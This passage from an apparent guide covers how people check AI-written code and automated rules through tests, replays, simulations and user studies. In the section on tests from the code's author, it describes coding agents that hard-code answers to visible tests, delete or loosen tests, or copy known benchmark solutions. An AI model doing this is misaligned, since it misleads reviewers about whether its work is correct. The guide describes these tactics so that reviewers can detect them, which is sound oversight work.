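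People made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic version (p = 0.01). They also made fewer with the program viewer, but that result fell short of the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.06). Neither addition significantly changed how long they took. When the questions were available, 93% of people used them, but only 45% opened the program viewer. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the questions helped more because they appeared without the user having to notice a mistake first.

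More than 50 other people started the study but did not finish it. The researchers counted errors from any task these people completed, but the ratings came only from those who finished the study, who may have liked the tool more. The questions made people somewhat more confident in their results but not measurably more willing to trust the program on other files, which was sensible given how FlashProg chooses its questions.

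FlashProg's questions can only cover cases that appear in the file. *Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples* (Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues, 2020) addresses this limit with REGAE, a tool for writing regular expressions, which are patterns that match text. Suppose a user wants to accept phone numbers that may start with a plus sign. One candidate pattern allows at most one plus sign and another allows any number. Both accept "91" and "+91", so a document containing only those would not reveal the difference. REGAE looks for text that one pattern accepts and the other rejects, such as "++91", and shows it to the user.

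Twelve computer science students each did one task with REGAE and another with a simpler version, in which they had to invent their own counterexamples or mark parts of the pattern as right or wrong.

| | REGAE | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Students who found a correct pattern within 15 minutes | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Average time, counting failures as 15 minutes | 7.3 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
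| Average rounds of searching | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| Confidence in the pattern, out of 7 | 7 | 3.5 |

REGAE also let students mark characters in their examples as fixed or as standing for a whole class, such as any digit. All 12 students valued this feature, and the study tested it together with the generated examples, so it is unclear how much the examples helped. But seven students reused generated examples as counterexamples, which suggests they found mistakes this way. Five wanted a small, representative set of examples instead of everything the tool generated.

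*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes TiCoder, which has a language model write several candidate programs and tests for one request, runs every test on every program, and asks the user about the test it ranks highest. The user can answer that the test is right, that it is wrong, or that the program was never meant to handle that input. For a request to find the elements shared by two lists, a useful test would show whether an element that appears twice in both lists should appear once or twice in the result.

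Lahiri reports that 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. The effect is large, but the study was small and used benchmark problems. Like a behaviour diff, TiCoder cannot reveal a mistake that all the candidates share.

### Picking the examples

Each step of the following procedure addresses a problem described above, but nobody has tested the procedure as a whole. A reviewer can follow it by hand for a short rule, and a toolmaker could automate most of it.

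1. **Start with the worry.** Ask what the reviewer most fears the artefact will do, and make that the first example. For the shop's refund policy, it might be a long run of refunds just under the limit.
2. **List the alternatives.** Write down other rules that the reviewer might easily mistake for this one, such as the same rule with one setting changed. For a program, ask the model for several versions, and include any other reading of the request that comes to mind.
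3. **Drop examples on which all the alternatives agree.** They can show that the software works, but not which rule the reviewer has. *CONTRA* (2026) applies a similar filter to a model's questions about code, checking whether plausible answers would change what the program does.
4. **Show both sides of each limit.** A refund of $499 and one of $500 reveal more about the policy than refunds of $20 and $5,000.
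5. **Ask for a prediction before showing the outcome.** A wrong or unsure answer shows that the reviewer has misunderstood the rule, or that the rule is not the one they want.
6. **Cross off the alternatives that no longer fit, and choose the next example from those that remain.** If the reviewer stops early, tell them how many are left and give an example of how they differ.

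## Testing generated code

An example becomes a test once someone has decided what the right result is and a computer can check for it. Software teams collect their tests in a test suite and rerun it after each change. Many people who check AI-written code use a much simpler method than this.

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 accounts by researchers who program, most of them at US universities. Each researcher described one recent task they had used an AI tool for and how they decided the result was acceptable.

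| Check | Share of accounts that mention it |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other picture | 16.2% |
| Relied on their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Ran a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |

The researchers wrote these accounts in July and August 2025, mostly about ChatGPT, and they may have left out some checks. O'Brien and colleagues counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant a test suite, so the 2.8% figure may be too low. But 28.7% of the same people said they regularly use unit tests, which check one small part of a program. Many of them therefore knew how to test code more thoroughly.

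If a program runs, the reviewer knows only that it didn't crash on that input. A script that averages the wrong column of a table can still run without an error. In 31 of the 88 accounts about debugging, running the code was the only check the person mentioned. Running the code can show that an error message has gone, but the AI may have deleted the step that caused it.

Some researchers were more careful, including one who ran the code on two small data files made so that the right answer was obvious. But people who reported more kinds of check were no more confident in their judgement. Confidence depended more on how much people trusted the tool and their own ability to do the task. A manager will therefore learn more by asking which inputs someone tried than by asking whether they are sure.

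### Where the right answer comes from

Every test needs an oracle to judge the output, and reviewers have a few to choose from:

| Oracle | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | Run the program and see whether it stops with an error | Any wrong answer |
| Worked answer | Work out the right output for a small input by hand | Mistakes on other inputs, and mistakes in the working |
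| General property | State something that is true of every right output | Wrong outputs for which it is also true |
| Older version | Run a trusted earlier version on the same input | Mistakes that both versions share |

A reviewer can combine them as follows:

1. Choose a few small inputs, using the written requirement and not the code.
2. Write down the right output for each before running the program, so that its output cannot sway the answer.
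3. Add inputs just below, exactly on and just above each limit. Also try an empty input, a single item and a tie.
4. State general properties, and let the computer generate hundreds of inputs to check them.
5. If there is a trusted older version, run both versions on the same inputs and find out why any outputs differ.

### One function with a mistake in it

Suppose a shop sends refunds to its bank in batches. It asks for a function that splits a list of refunds into batches of a given size and keeps them in order. Only the last batch may be smaller. This invented Python function contains one deliberate mistake:

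```python
def batches(refunds, size):
    result = []
    for start in range(0, len(refunds) - 1, size):
        result.append(refunds[start:start + size])
    return result
```

The third line sets where each batch starts. Python counts positions from 0, so with a batch size of two, batches should start at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on until the end of the list. The "- 1" makes the function stop one position too early.

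A reviewer writes three example tests, using letters for refunds:

| Refunds | Batch size | Right output |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 2 | (A, B), (C, D) |
| A, B, C, D, E | 3 | (A, B, C), (D, E) |
| None | 2 | No batches |

The function passes all three. The mistake matters only when the last batch should contain exactly one refund. With five refunds and a batch size of two, the last batch should start at position 4, counting from zero, but the function stops before then. The fifth customer never receives the money, and nothing crashes. A boundary test with one refund more than a full batch would reveal the mistake, because the function returns only (A, B) when given A, B and C with a batch size of two.

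A property test can find the mistake without anyone thinking of that case. One property is that joining the batches should give back the original list. The computer generates random lists and batch sizes, and the test fails when a list is one refund longer than a whole number of batches. Many tools then search for the simplest input that fails. Here it is a single refund, for which the function returns no batches.

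If the batch size is always 100 and the lists have between 1 and 1,000 refunds, only ten of the possible lengths reveal the mistake. A run of 100 random lists would then miss it about 37% of the time (0.99^100). With a batch size of two, half of all lengths reveal it, so the generator should include small batch sizes as well as realistic ones.

This property also allows some wrong answers, such as putting all the refunds in one huge batch. The reviewer can rule that out by requiring that no batch exceed the given size, but a function that put each refund in its own batch would still pass. The reviewer also needs two more properties, that every batch except the last is full and that no batch is empty. Together, the four properties leave only one possible output for each input.

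The reviewer now removes the "- 1" and uses mutation testing to check how good the tests are. This means deliberately adding one small mistake at a time to the correct code and rerunning the tests. If all the tests still pass, they cannot detect that mistake.

| Deliberate change | Effect | Three example tests | "Joined batches equal the original list" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop looking one position early | Loses a refund that should be alone in the last batch | Miss it | Catches it |
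| Stop looking one position late | Adds an empty batch when every batch is full | Catch it | Misses it |
| End each batch one position early | Loses the last refund in every full batch | Catch it | Catches it |
| Start from the second refund | Loses the first refund | Catch it | Catches it |

The examples and the property each miss one mistake that the other catches, so the reviewer should keep both. Some missed changes don't point to a weak test, because they make no difference to what the program does. For instance, Python stops at the end of a list anyway, so adding an instruction to stop there would change nothing. Somebody has to decide whether each missed change matters. Mutation testing can also be slow for a large program, since every change means running the tests again.

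### Watching the values as the code runs

Running code also helps people judge it when they can see what happens inside. Live programming displays the values a program produces at each line and updates them as the programmer types. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this helps people check AI-written Python. Eight people used an editor with a live display, and nine used one with an ordinary "Run" button. Each of the 17 participants, most of them students, did two tasks and saw five AI suggestions for each.

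In the first task, participants had to find the most common pair of letters in a text and settle any tie alphabetically. None of the suggestions was correct. Three people without the live display submitted code that ignored the tie rule. One had never run the code, and the other two had each run only one suggestion, whose final output did not show that there was a tie. One of those two had also trusted a comment that described the code as settling ties alphabetically. Five of the eight people with the live display found the problem by looking at the intermediate values, which showed two pairs with the same count.

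The second task was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the suggestions were correct. Three people without the live display ran out of time before they finished checking.

All six failures happened without the live display, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant for either task (p = 0.206). People with the live display found the second task significantly less demanding, and they spent less of their time reading the suggestions (a median of 14%, compared with 30%). Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that live programming prevents both blind acceptance and needless distrust of AI-written code. Their data suggest that it might, but it would take a larger study to show this.

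### Agreeing on tests before reading the code

Somewhat stronger evidence supports TiCoder, which asks users about tests before showing them programs. TiCoder ranks the tests by counting how many candidate programs pass and fail each one, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. A test that splits the programs evenly scores 1, and a test that they all pass scores 0.

In the user study in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, 15 people each did three short Python tasks. Each task had five programs, one correct and four with mistakes made by GPT-3.5. Participants had to find the correct program, or report that there wasn't one. Each person used a different assistant for each task. One assistant showed all five programs. Another first showed two tests with proposed outputs and asked whether each was right. A third showed the same inputs and asked the person to supply the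 outputs. The last two then removed any program inconsistent with the person's answers.

| | No tests | Judge proposed outputs | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 5 min 28 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 14 s |
| Average mental load, from 0 to 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Participants who judged proposed outputs did significantly better than those who had no tests. Participants who supplied the outputs themselves did not, although both methods significantly reduced mental load. Differences in time were not significant. The experimenters chose tests that each eliminated at least one wrong program, so the study measures how much good tests help but not how often a model produces them. Nine of the 15 participants worked at universities, and results for professional developers might differ.

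One task shows how easily people get an expected output wrong. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed output agreed with it, but half of the people who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3, the first gap inside the list. Nobody was shown 3 as a proposed output, so it's unclear how many would have accepted it.

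If a user answers one of TiCoder's questions incorrectly, the tool removes every correct program. In simulations where every answer was right, asking up to five questions raised the share of correct programs by an average of about 46 percentage points, but real users would probably gain less. Reviewers who write expected outputs in advance can also make mistakes that lead them to reject correct code. When a program's output differs from the expected output, the reviewer should reread the requirement before deciding which output is wrong.

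There is little newer evidence on whether running code improves people's judgement. When Balepur and colleagues piloted VibeJam, five computer science students with experience of AI coding found it easy to review changes and test their websites, but nobody measured how many mistakes they caught.

### Tests that accept wrong code or reject right code

An incorrect program can pass its tests if they are too easy. EvalPlus, a 2023 project, added many more tests to existing sets of short programming problems and exposed incorrect programs that had passed the original tests. Shen and colleagues' stricter tests did the same for the Django patches.

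The opposite mistake is also common, even in tests that experts have checked. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind those patches, has 500 problems, and three engineers reviewed each one before OpenAI published the set in 2024. Each problem has some tests that fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, and others that should pass both before and after, to check that the fix didn't break anything else.

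OpenAI later looked again at 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

- **Tests that require a particular solution (35.5%).** One set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation". The problem description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
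- **Tests that check for something extra (18.8%).** One description asks for a single fix to a mathematical function, but the tests also check two other fixes that the original programmer made at the same time.
- **Other faults (5.1%).**

The 59.4% rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. The faulty problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and OpenAI did not audit the remaining problems. OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in how benchmarks score them, but the research organisation Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

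OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Experienced engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

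Some of these tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. A team that uses AI to check its tests may therefore miss many weak ones.

A reviewer should compare a failing test with the written requirement before asking an AI agent to make the test pass. If the test is wrong, the agent may change correct code to match it.

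### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with the judgement of people who maintain real projects in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes.

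To allow for differences in the maintainers' standards, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected some changes because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and others only because the code was untidy or did not follow the project's conventions. The half they rejected may therefore include changes that would have behaved correctly. Tests rarely check for untidy code. The AI systems also had no chance to revise their code in response to comments, which human developers normally have. But METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

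The maintainers also reviewed some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. METR found only one problem where the tests had rejected a change that was good enough to merge. METR's sample included failures by weaker models, whose code probably had more ordinary mistakes, which may explain why this result seems to contradict OpenAI's audit.

An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's solutions passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 solutions in detail, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. One of the four still had a fault in its main function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four ready.

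### Tests from the author of the code

Coding agents often submit tests with their code, and a reviewer may mistake these for independent evidence. A model that misunderstands a request can put the same error in both. If it misreads Lahiri's request about duplicates, for example, it may write a test that expects the same wrong list its program returns. A model that writes tests by looking at finished code can also record a fault as correct behaviour. It might run the faulty refund function on a single refund, see that it returns no batches, and write a test that requires that result.

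*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the new tests also passed on the old code, so they could show that a change broke nothing, but not that it made anything faster. Of 30 merged fixes that the researchers measured, 18 met their standard for a real improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse.

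If an agent claims to have fixed something, reviewers can run the new tests on the old code, where at least one should fail. This works like a mutation test, except that the mistake is already in the old code. It is also better to write the expected outputs from the requirement before the agent starts, or to ask somebody who has not seen the code to write them. A separate session with the same model may misinterpret the requirement in the same way.

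An agent that can see the tests may also fit its code to them. Suppose the reviewer adds a test with three refunds and a batch size of two, and asks an agent to make the refund function pass. The agent could add a line that returns the right answer for those three refunds and leave the mistake for every other list. All the example tests would then pass. Randomly generated inputs make this much harder, because the agent cannot list them in advance.

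Programs can also pass because a model has found or remembered somebody else's answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that were almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for, and the model recalled it from information about a later version of Django. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. METR excluded several runs from its 2025 comparison because the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. A copied solution may work, but it is poor evidence of how the model will do on a new task.

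New private code usually has no published solution to copy, so the main risk is that the agent fits its code to the tests or changes the tests. A team can keep some tests where the agent cannot read them and run those only at the end. The reviewer should also check the diff for tests that the agent deleted, skipped or loosened, and ask for a reason for each change before counting how many tests pass.

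## Simulating and replaying before release

A test usually checks one response to one input. An artefact that runs for weeks also affects the situations it meets later. A heating rule, for example, warms the room that its own sensor measures. Reviewers can watch behaviour over time before release in three ways:

| Set-up | What the artefact responds to | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
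| Simulation | A model of the world, which changes when the artefact acts | Mistakes would be dangerous or expensive, or the situation is rare | The model may be wrong |
| Replay | Recorded events | A good record exists, and the artefact's actions have little effect on what happens next | The record stays the same whatever the artefact does |
| Shadow running | Live events, while software only logs what the artefact would have done | The artefact is nearly ready, and current conditions matter | The world cannot react to actions that never happen |

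The log-only mode for AWS's access policies is a form of shadow running. It tests a policy on live requests, which can include kinds that no old record contains, but the reviewer has to wait for them to arrive. If a dangerous request arrives once a year, a week of shadow running has about a 2% chance of including it.

The three set-ups work well together. A team can start with a replay, which may take only minutes, then simulate the cases that are too dangerous or rare to wait for, and then run the code or policy in shadow before releasing it to a few users.

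### Where a replay goes wrong

Suppose a householder wants to test a new heating rule on temperatures recorded last night, when the heating was off. At the start of each hour, the rule turns the heating on for that hour if the room is below 18 degrees. The room gains two degrees in an hour with heating and loses one in an hour without it.

| Time | Recorded temperature | Heating in the replay | Temperature if the rule had really run | Heating if the rule had really run |
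|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a.m. | 18 | Off | 18 | Off |
| 2 a.m. | 17 | On | 17 | On |
| 3 a.m. | 16 | On | 19 | Off |
| 4 a.m. | 15 | On | 18 | Off |
| 5 a.m. | 14 | On | 17 | On |

The replay predicts four hours of heating, but the rule would have used only two. The replay is correct until 2 a.m., when the rule first turns the heating on. The heating stayed off last night, so the temperatures recorded after that point are lower than they would have been under the rule. Shadow running would produce the same error, because the software would log "on" while the heating stayed off.

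The later rows still correctly show what the rule would do in a room at 16 or 15 degrees. A reviewer can therefore use a replay to judge single decisions, but should not trust totals or sequences after the first action that differs from the record.

People also change what they do in response to an artefact. If the shop replays last month's refunds through its new policy, it will see that the policy blocks a refund of $900. Once blocked, the agent might ask for two refunds of $450 instead, but the replay won't show this because nothing blocked the agent last month.

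People may not want a rule that closely matches the record, either. Zhang also built Trace2TAP, which proposes automation rules based on what people have done by hand. Its users sometimes chose rules that scored worse on precision (the share of a rule's actions that match what the person did) or recall (the share of the person's actions that the rule would have performed). For example, someone who often forgets to turn off a light may want a rule that turns it off, even when they left it on in the past.

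### Testing moderation rules on old posts

Replay suits online moderation better than it suits heating, because most posts would be the same whether or not a moderator had removed an earlier one. Song, Lee and colleagues (2023) built *ModSandbox*, a replay tool for the volunteers who run communities on Reddit, a discussion site. These moderators write rules for AutoModerator, a program that can remove or comment on posts containing certain words. Reddit gave them no way to see a rule's effects in advance, and some published test posts from spare accounts.

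ModSandbox imports a community's existing posts and colours the ones a draft rule would catch. It also shows what share of posts the rule catches and which word triggered each match. The moderator can give it examples of posts the rule should catch. A language-processing model then compares other posts with these and lists likely misses and false alarms first.

Twenty moderators wrote rules for 595 posts from a forum about computing careers. One task was to catch posts asking how to get a computing job without a relevant degree, and the other was to catch posts related to Covid-19. Everyone first wrote the best rules they could in a basic system that could search and sort posts but not preview a rule. Ten people then revised their rules with ModSandbox, while the other ten tried again in the basic system.

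The preview revealed some very broad rules. One moderator's first attempt at the degree task caught 552 of the 595 posts, and the revised version caught 108. In the comparison group, six of the ten moderators left their rules unchanged in both tasks.

Song and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how much the moderators in each group agreed on which posts to catch. Kappa is 0 when moderators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely.

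| Task and group | First try | Second try |
|---|---|---|
| Degree questions, basic system twice | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| Degree questions, then ModSandbox | 0.037 | 0.156 |
| Covid-19, basic system twice | 0.773 | 0.676 |
| Covid-19, then ModSandbox | 0.614 | 0.732 |

Agreement rose with ModSandbox and fell without it, although it remained low for the degree questions. Agreement does not establish accuracy, because ten people can make the same mistake. Song and colleagues hired two people to make a list of right answers for scoring the rules, but the pair often disagreed. The researchers instead measured how similar the caught posts were to three examples. ModSandbox improved this similarity for the degree questions, but the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and it made no significant difference for Covid-19.

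Moderators rated the list of likely mistakes as the most useful feature, with an average of 5.7 out of 7. It worked well for the degree questions, which resemble each other, and less well for Covid-19, which came up in posts about many subjects. One moderator worried that relying on the list would mean missing important posts. To help catch these, a reviewer could also check a random sample of posts from outside the list.

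Reddit has since adopted a similar kind of replay. Android Authority reports that Reddit's new Rules Hub uses a language model to enforce rules that moderators write, and that moderators can test a rule on older posts before switching it on. They can also have the system queue posts for a person to judge. However, testing on old posts doesn't reveal how people will adapt to a rule. Song and colleagues note that users already misspell banned words to get past filters, and these misspellings may appear only once a rule is active.

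### Thirty people in a simulated house

Researchers can use a simulated house to give many people the same faulty rules without installing devices in anyone's home. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) observed 30 people in the United States for a total of 84 hours as they repaired home-automation rules. Participants moved through a 3-D house with 162 devices, used whichever devices they liked and could speed up time.

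The researchers wrote five sets of rules that were nearly right. In one, a rule opened the bedroom blind when the room became dark, to let in more sunlight. Turning off the lights at bedtime also made the room dark, so the blind opened at night. Each participant acted out a daily routine, saw the fault happen and then tried to fix it. Ten people used each of these methods:

- **Editing by hand:** They changed the rules without help.
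- **Marking mistakes:** In TapDebug, they chose a device and an action, said whether the action should happen more or less often, and marked when it had gone wrong. The tool then proposed fixes.
- **Inferred mistakes:** They made the same choices, but the software worked out the times from what they had done. If someone closed a blind within a minute of a rule opening it, the software counted the opening as a mistake.

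TapDebug uses a mathematical solver and no language model. It finds fixes by replaying the history:

1. Consider four kinds of change: adding a condition, deleting a condition, adding a rule and deleting a rule.
2. Rerun the recorded events around each mistake with the change in place.
3. Keep any change that corrects more than 30% of the mistakes.
4. Rank the changes. Each corrected mistake adds one point, each good action lost subtracts one, and each extra action at another time subtracts a quarter.

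The penalty for extra actions is small because people in pilot tests often welcomed them, sometimes at moments they had forgotten to mark.

Each participant attempted all five tasks, for a total of 150 sessions. Two researchers judged whether each repair was completely correct. The table combines counts from the paper's text and appendix, which sometimes give only a limit instead of an exact count.

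| Fault | By hand, of 10 | Marking mistakes, of 10 | Inferred mistakes, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The light turns on when the room is already bright | 1 or 2 | 9 | At least 4 |
| 2. The blind opens when it is dark outside | 1 | 5 or 6 | 5 or 6 |
| 3. The light turns on too late in winter | 5 | 8 | At least 6 |
| 4. The garage door sometimes stays open | 0 | 7 | At most 5 |
| 5. The entrance gate sometimes stays open all night | 2 | 6 | 0 |

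People who edited by hand succeeded in nine or ten of their 50 sessions, while those who marked mistakes succeeded in about 35. Marking mistakes was significantly better than editing by hand for faults 1, 4 and 5, while inferring mistakes was significantly better than editing by hand only for fault 1. Inference failed for the gate because its owner was asleep and did not react until morning, and the software never proposed a correct fix for it.

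Marking took an average of almost 11 minutes per task, compared with about five minutes by hand and six with inferred mistakes. Ratings of ease of use were almost the same for all three methods.

A repair could also work in the simulated routine and still be bad. The garage door had a rule that closed it after two minutes unless an infrared sensor detected something in the way at that moment, in which case the door stayed open. Deleting the sensor condition would solve this, but the door could then close on a person, so Zhang and colleagues marked that repair as incorrect. A reviewer who checked only whether the door closed would have approved it, so a simulation should also include the situations the original rule was meant to prevent.

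### Choosing a fix is still hard

The software generated fixes, but people still had to recognise which ones were correct. In ten of the 100 sessions with generated fixes, participants rejected every correct fix they saw. One woman wrongly thought that adding a condition would make a rule act more often, so she rejected a fix that would have kept the blind closed.

People editing by hand were confused about how rules work in 21 sessions, and none of those ended in a correct repair. With generated fixes, according to the paper's text, 14 of 23 such sessions succeeded when people marked mistakes and 12 of 20 when the software inferred them. But the appendix gives those figures for sessions in which people misread something, and gives 4 of 13 and 1 of 8 for confusion about rule logic. Generated fixes probably helped confused people, but much less than the text suggests.

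Misreading was far more common with generated fixes than with editing by hand. People confused "office" with "outside", or "above" with "below". The counts in the text are 28 cases among people who marked mistakes, 18 among those with inferred mistakes and one among those who edited by hand, but the appendix gives 23, 20 and three. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread rules they did not write. People with generated fixes also had more unfamiliar rules to read, which may explain part of the difference. Someone reviewing rules from a language model is also reading unfamiliar rules they did not write. Displaying the device and the direction of change in bold could prevent some misreadings.

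For each fix, the software offered a replay showing which past actions the fix would have added or cancelled. Participants used the replay to decide in only nine of the 100 sessions, even though the researchers had explained it beforehand. As with access permissions, a small display beside each fix might work better.

These results come from small groups, and the researchers led everyone through a routine that exposed the fault. At home, people would have to notice it themselves. The software also drew its fixes from a short list of standard changes, while a language model could propose much stranger ones.

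### Choosing moments from a controller's behaviour

A simulator can record thousands of hours of a learned controller at work, far more than a reviewer can watch. A policy summary is a short selection from such a recording. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, selects the moments when the controller's choice matters most. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) explains how it works:

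1. Run the controller and record each situation and action.
2. Score each situation by how much the choice of action affects the outcome.
3. Choose the highest-scoring situations.
4. Show each one as a short clip, including some of the steps around it.

For a robot arm carrying a glass, moving over the middle of a table would score low and reaching the edge would score high, because the glass may break if the arm lets go there.

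*I Don't Think So* (2021) reports that HIGHLIGHTS summaries help people understand what a controller can do. It also notes that the summaries of two controllers can look the same if they act alike in the most important situations, even if their abilities differ greatly elsewhere. The paper proposes showing situations where the two controllers disagree, in effect a behaviour diff for learned controllers.

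People also draw different conclusions from the same clips. If a clip shows a delivery robot going around a puddle, one viewer may infer that it tries to stay dry and will avoid snow too, while another may expect it to detour only around similar puddles. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found that people reason in both ways, depending on the context, and that their predictions could improve when the method for choosing clips matched the way they reasoned. As with rule previews, it therefore helps to ask the reviewer for predictions, in this case about new situations.

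### Summaries in words

A language model can describe the patterns in a recording so that the viewer doesn't have to find them. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) recorded 50 runs of each of seven controllers in simple grid worlds. Software turned each controller's observations and actions into sentences, and GPT-4-turbo summarised them. According to one summary, a controller avoided moving obstacles well but sometimes took needless turns when the obstacles were close together.

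In a user study, people preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS videos and were as good or better at identifying which controller was being described. That task tests whether people can tell controllers apart, but not whether they would notice an unsafe one. The summaries largely matched descriptions by six experts, although Admoni and colleagues warn that language models can describe behaviour that didn't happen.

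A summary also cannot include a failure that isn't in the recording. If a controller fails in one run out of 200, 50 runs have a 78% chance of containing no failure (0.995^50).

Summaries become harder to interpret when several machines work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested two displays on 20 people. One showed each machine's most likely sequence of tasks side by side, and the other summarised how the machines coordinated. People answered more questions about coordination correctly with the coordination summary.

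The side-by-side display can mislead because the machines' most likely behaviours may never occur together. Suppose two robots share a workshop. Each uses the only drill in 40% of runs, more often than it does any other job, but they never both use it in the same run. A display of each robot's most likely job would show both using the drill, and a reviewer might reject the system for a collision that cannot happen.

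### Searching for the most likely failure

Instead of waiting for a failure to turn up in a recording, software can look for one. Adaptive stress testing controls everything around the artefact and learns how to make it fail. For a self-driving car, it can add sensor errors, make other cars brake or move pedestrians, as *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes. It looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as follows:

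maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here s is the state of the simulated world at each step, a is what the surroundings do, and P is the probability of the whole sequence. E is the set of failure states, such as every state in which the car has hit something. The search tries many sequences and penalizes those that end without a failure. It can make the penalty smaller for near misses, which helps guide it toward failures.

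Suppose a simulated car can hit a pedestrian in two ways. In the first, the sensors fail three times in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so the sequence has a probability of 1 in a million. In the second, the pedestrian steps out suddenly (1 in 100) and the sensors fail once (1 in 100), which gives 1 in 10,000. The search should return the second because it is 100 times more likely. Engineers can then decide whether a better controller would have avoided the collision.

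The search requires no information about the controller's inner workings, so it is suitable for large learned controllers. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used it to find likely near-collisions between aircraft in tests of a prototype warning system. The paper also describes a version that looks for cases where one system fails and another does not, which a team can use to check whether an update has introduced new dangers.

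Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the basic method tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and that it keeps finding the same kind. They found a wider range of failures after adding knowledge about driving to the scores. The 2023 paper uses critical situations chosen by human experts to guide the search.

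These experiments compare ways of finding failures but don't test whether reviewers who see the results make better decisions. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because a failure may depend on an event that the simulator doesn't include or take more attempts to find than the team could run.

Someone also has to define failure. A collision is easy to detect, but software may not detect that a robot has frightened a patient or blocked a corridor. *Human-In-The-Loop Oracle Learning for Simulation-Based Testing* (Chia, Kang and Timperley, 2025) proposes having a person label some runs as good or bad so that software can learn to label the rest. The framework has no results from users yet, and the software could also learn the person's mistakes.

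### When the simulator differs from the world

Detailed simulators are slow, but simple ones leave out things that matter. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first search a fast, simple simulator for sequences of events that lead to failure. Each sequence then becomes the starting point for a second search in a detailed simulator, which adapts the sequence until it causes a failure there too. In their case studies, this took significantly fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching there from the start.

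Combining a simple simulator with a detailed one saves time, but it can miss failures that the simple one cannot produce. If the simple simulator has no rain, for example, it will never produce a crash on a wet road, so a team should also spend some time searching the detailed simulator directly.

Even a detailed simulator may have the wrong friction, sensor noise or control delays. The team can check by running some of the same situations in both the simulator and the real world. Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 98% of simulated attempts but fails three of ten real ones. If its real success rate were also 98%, three or more failures would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 sets of ten attempts, so the simulator is almost certainly too optimistic. Ten successes would be much less informative, because an arm that really fails one time in ten would still succeed ten times in a row about 35% of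 the time.

If the team is unsure of important values in the simulator, such as friction, it can run the simulation with a range of them. A robot arm that works only when the simulated friction is exactly right is not ready to be used on a real table.

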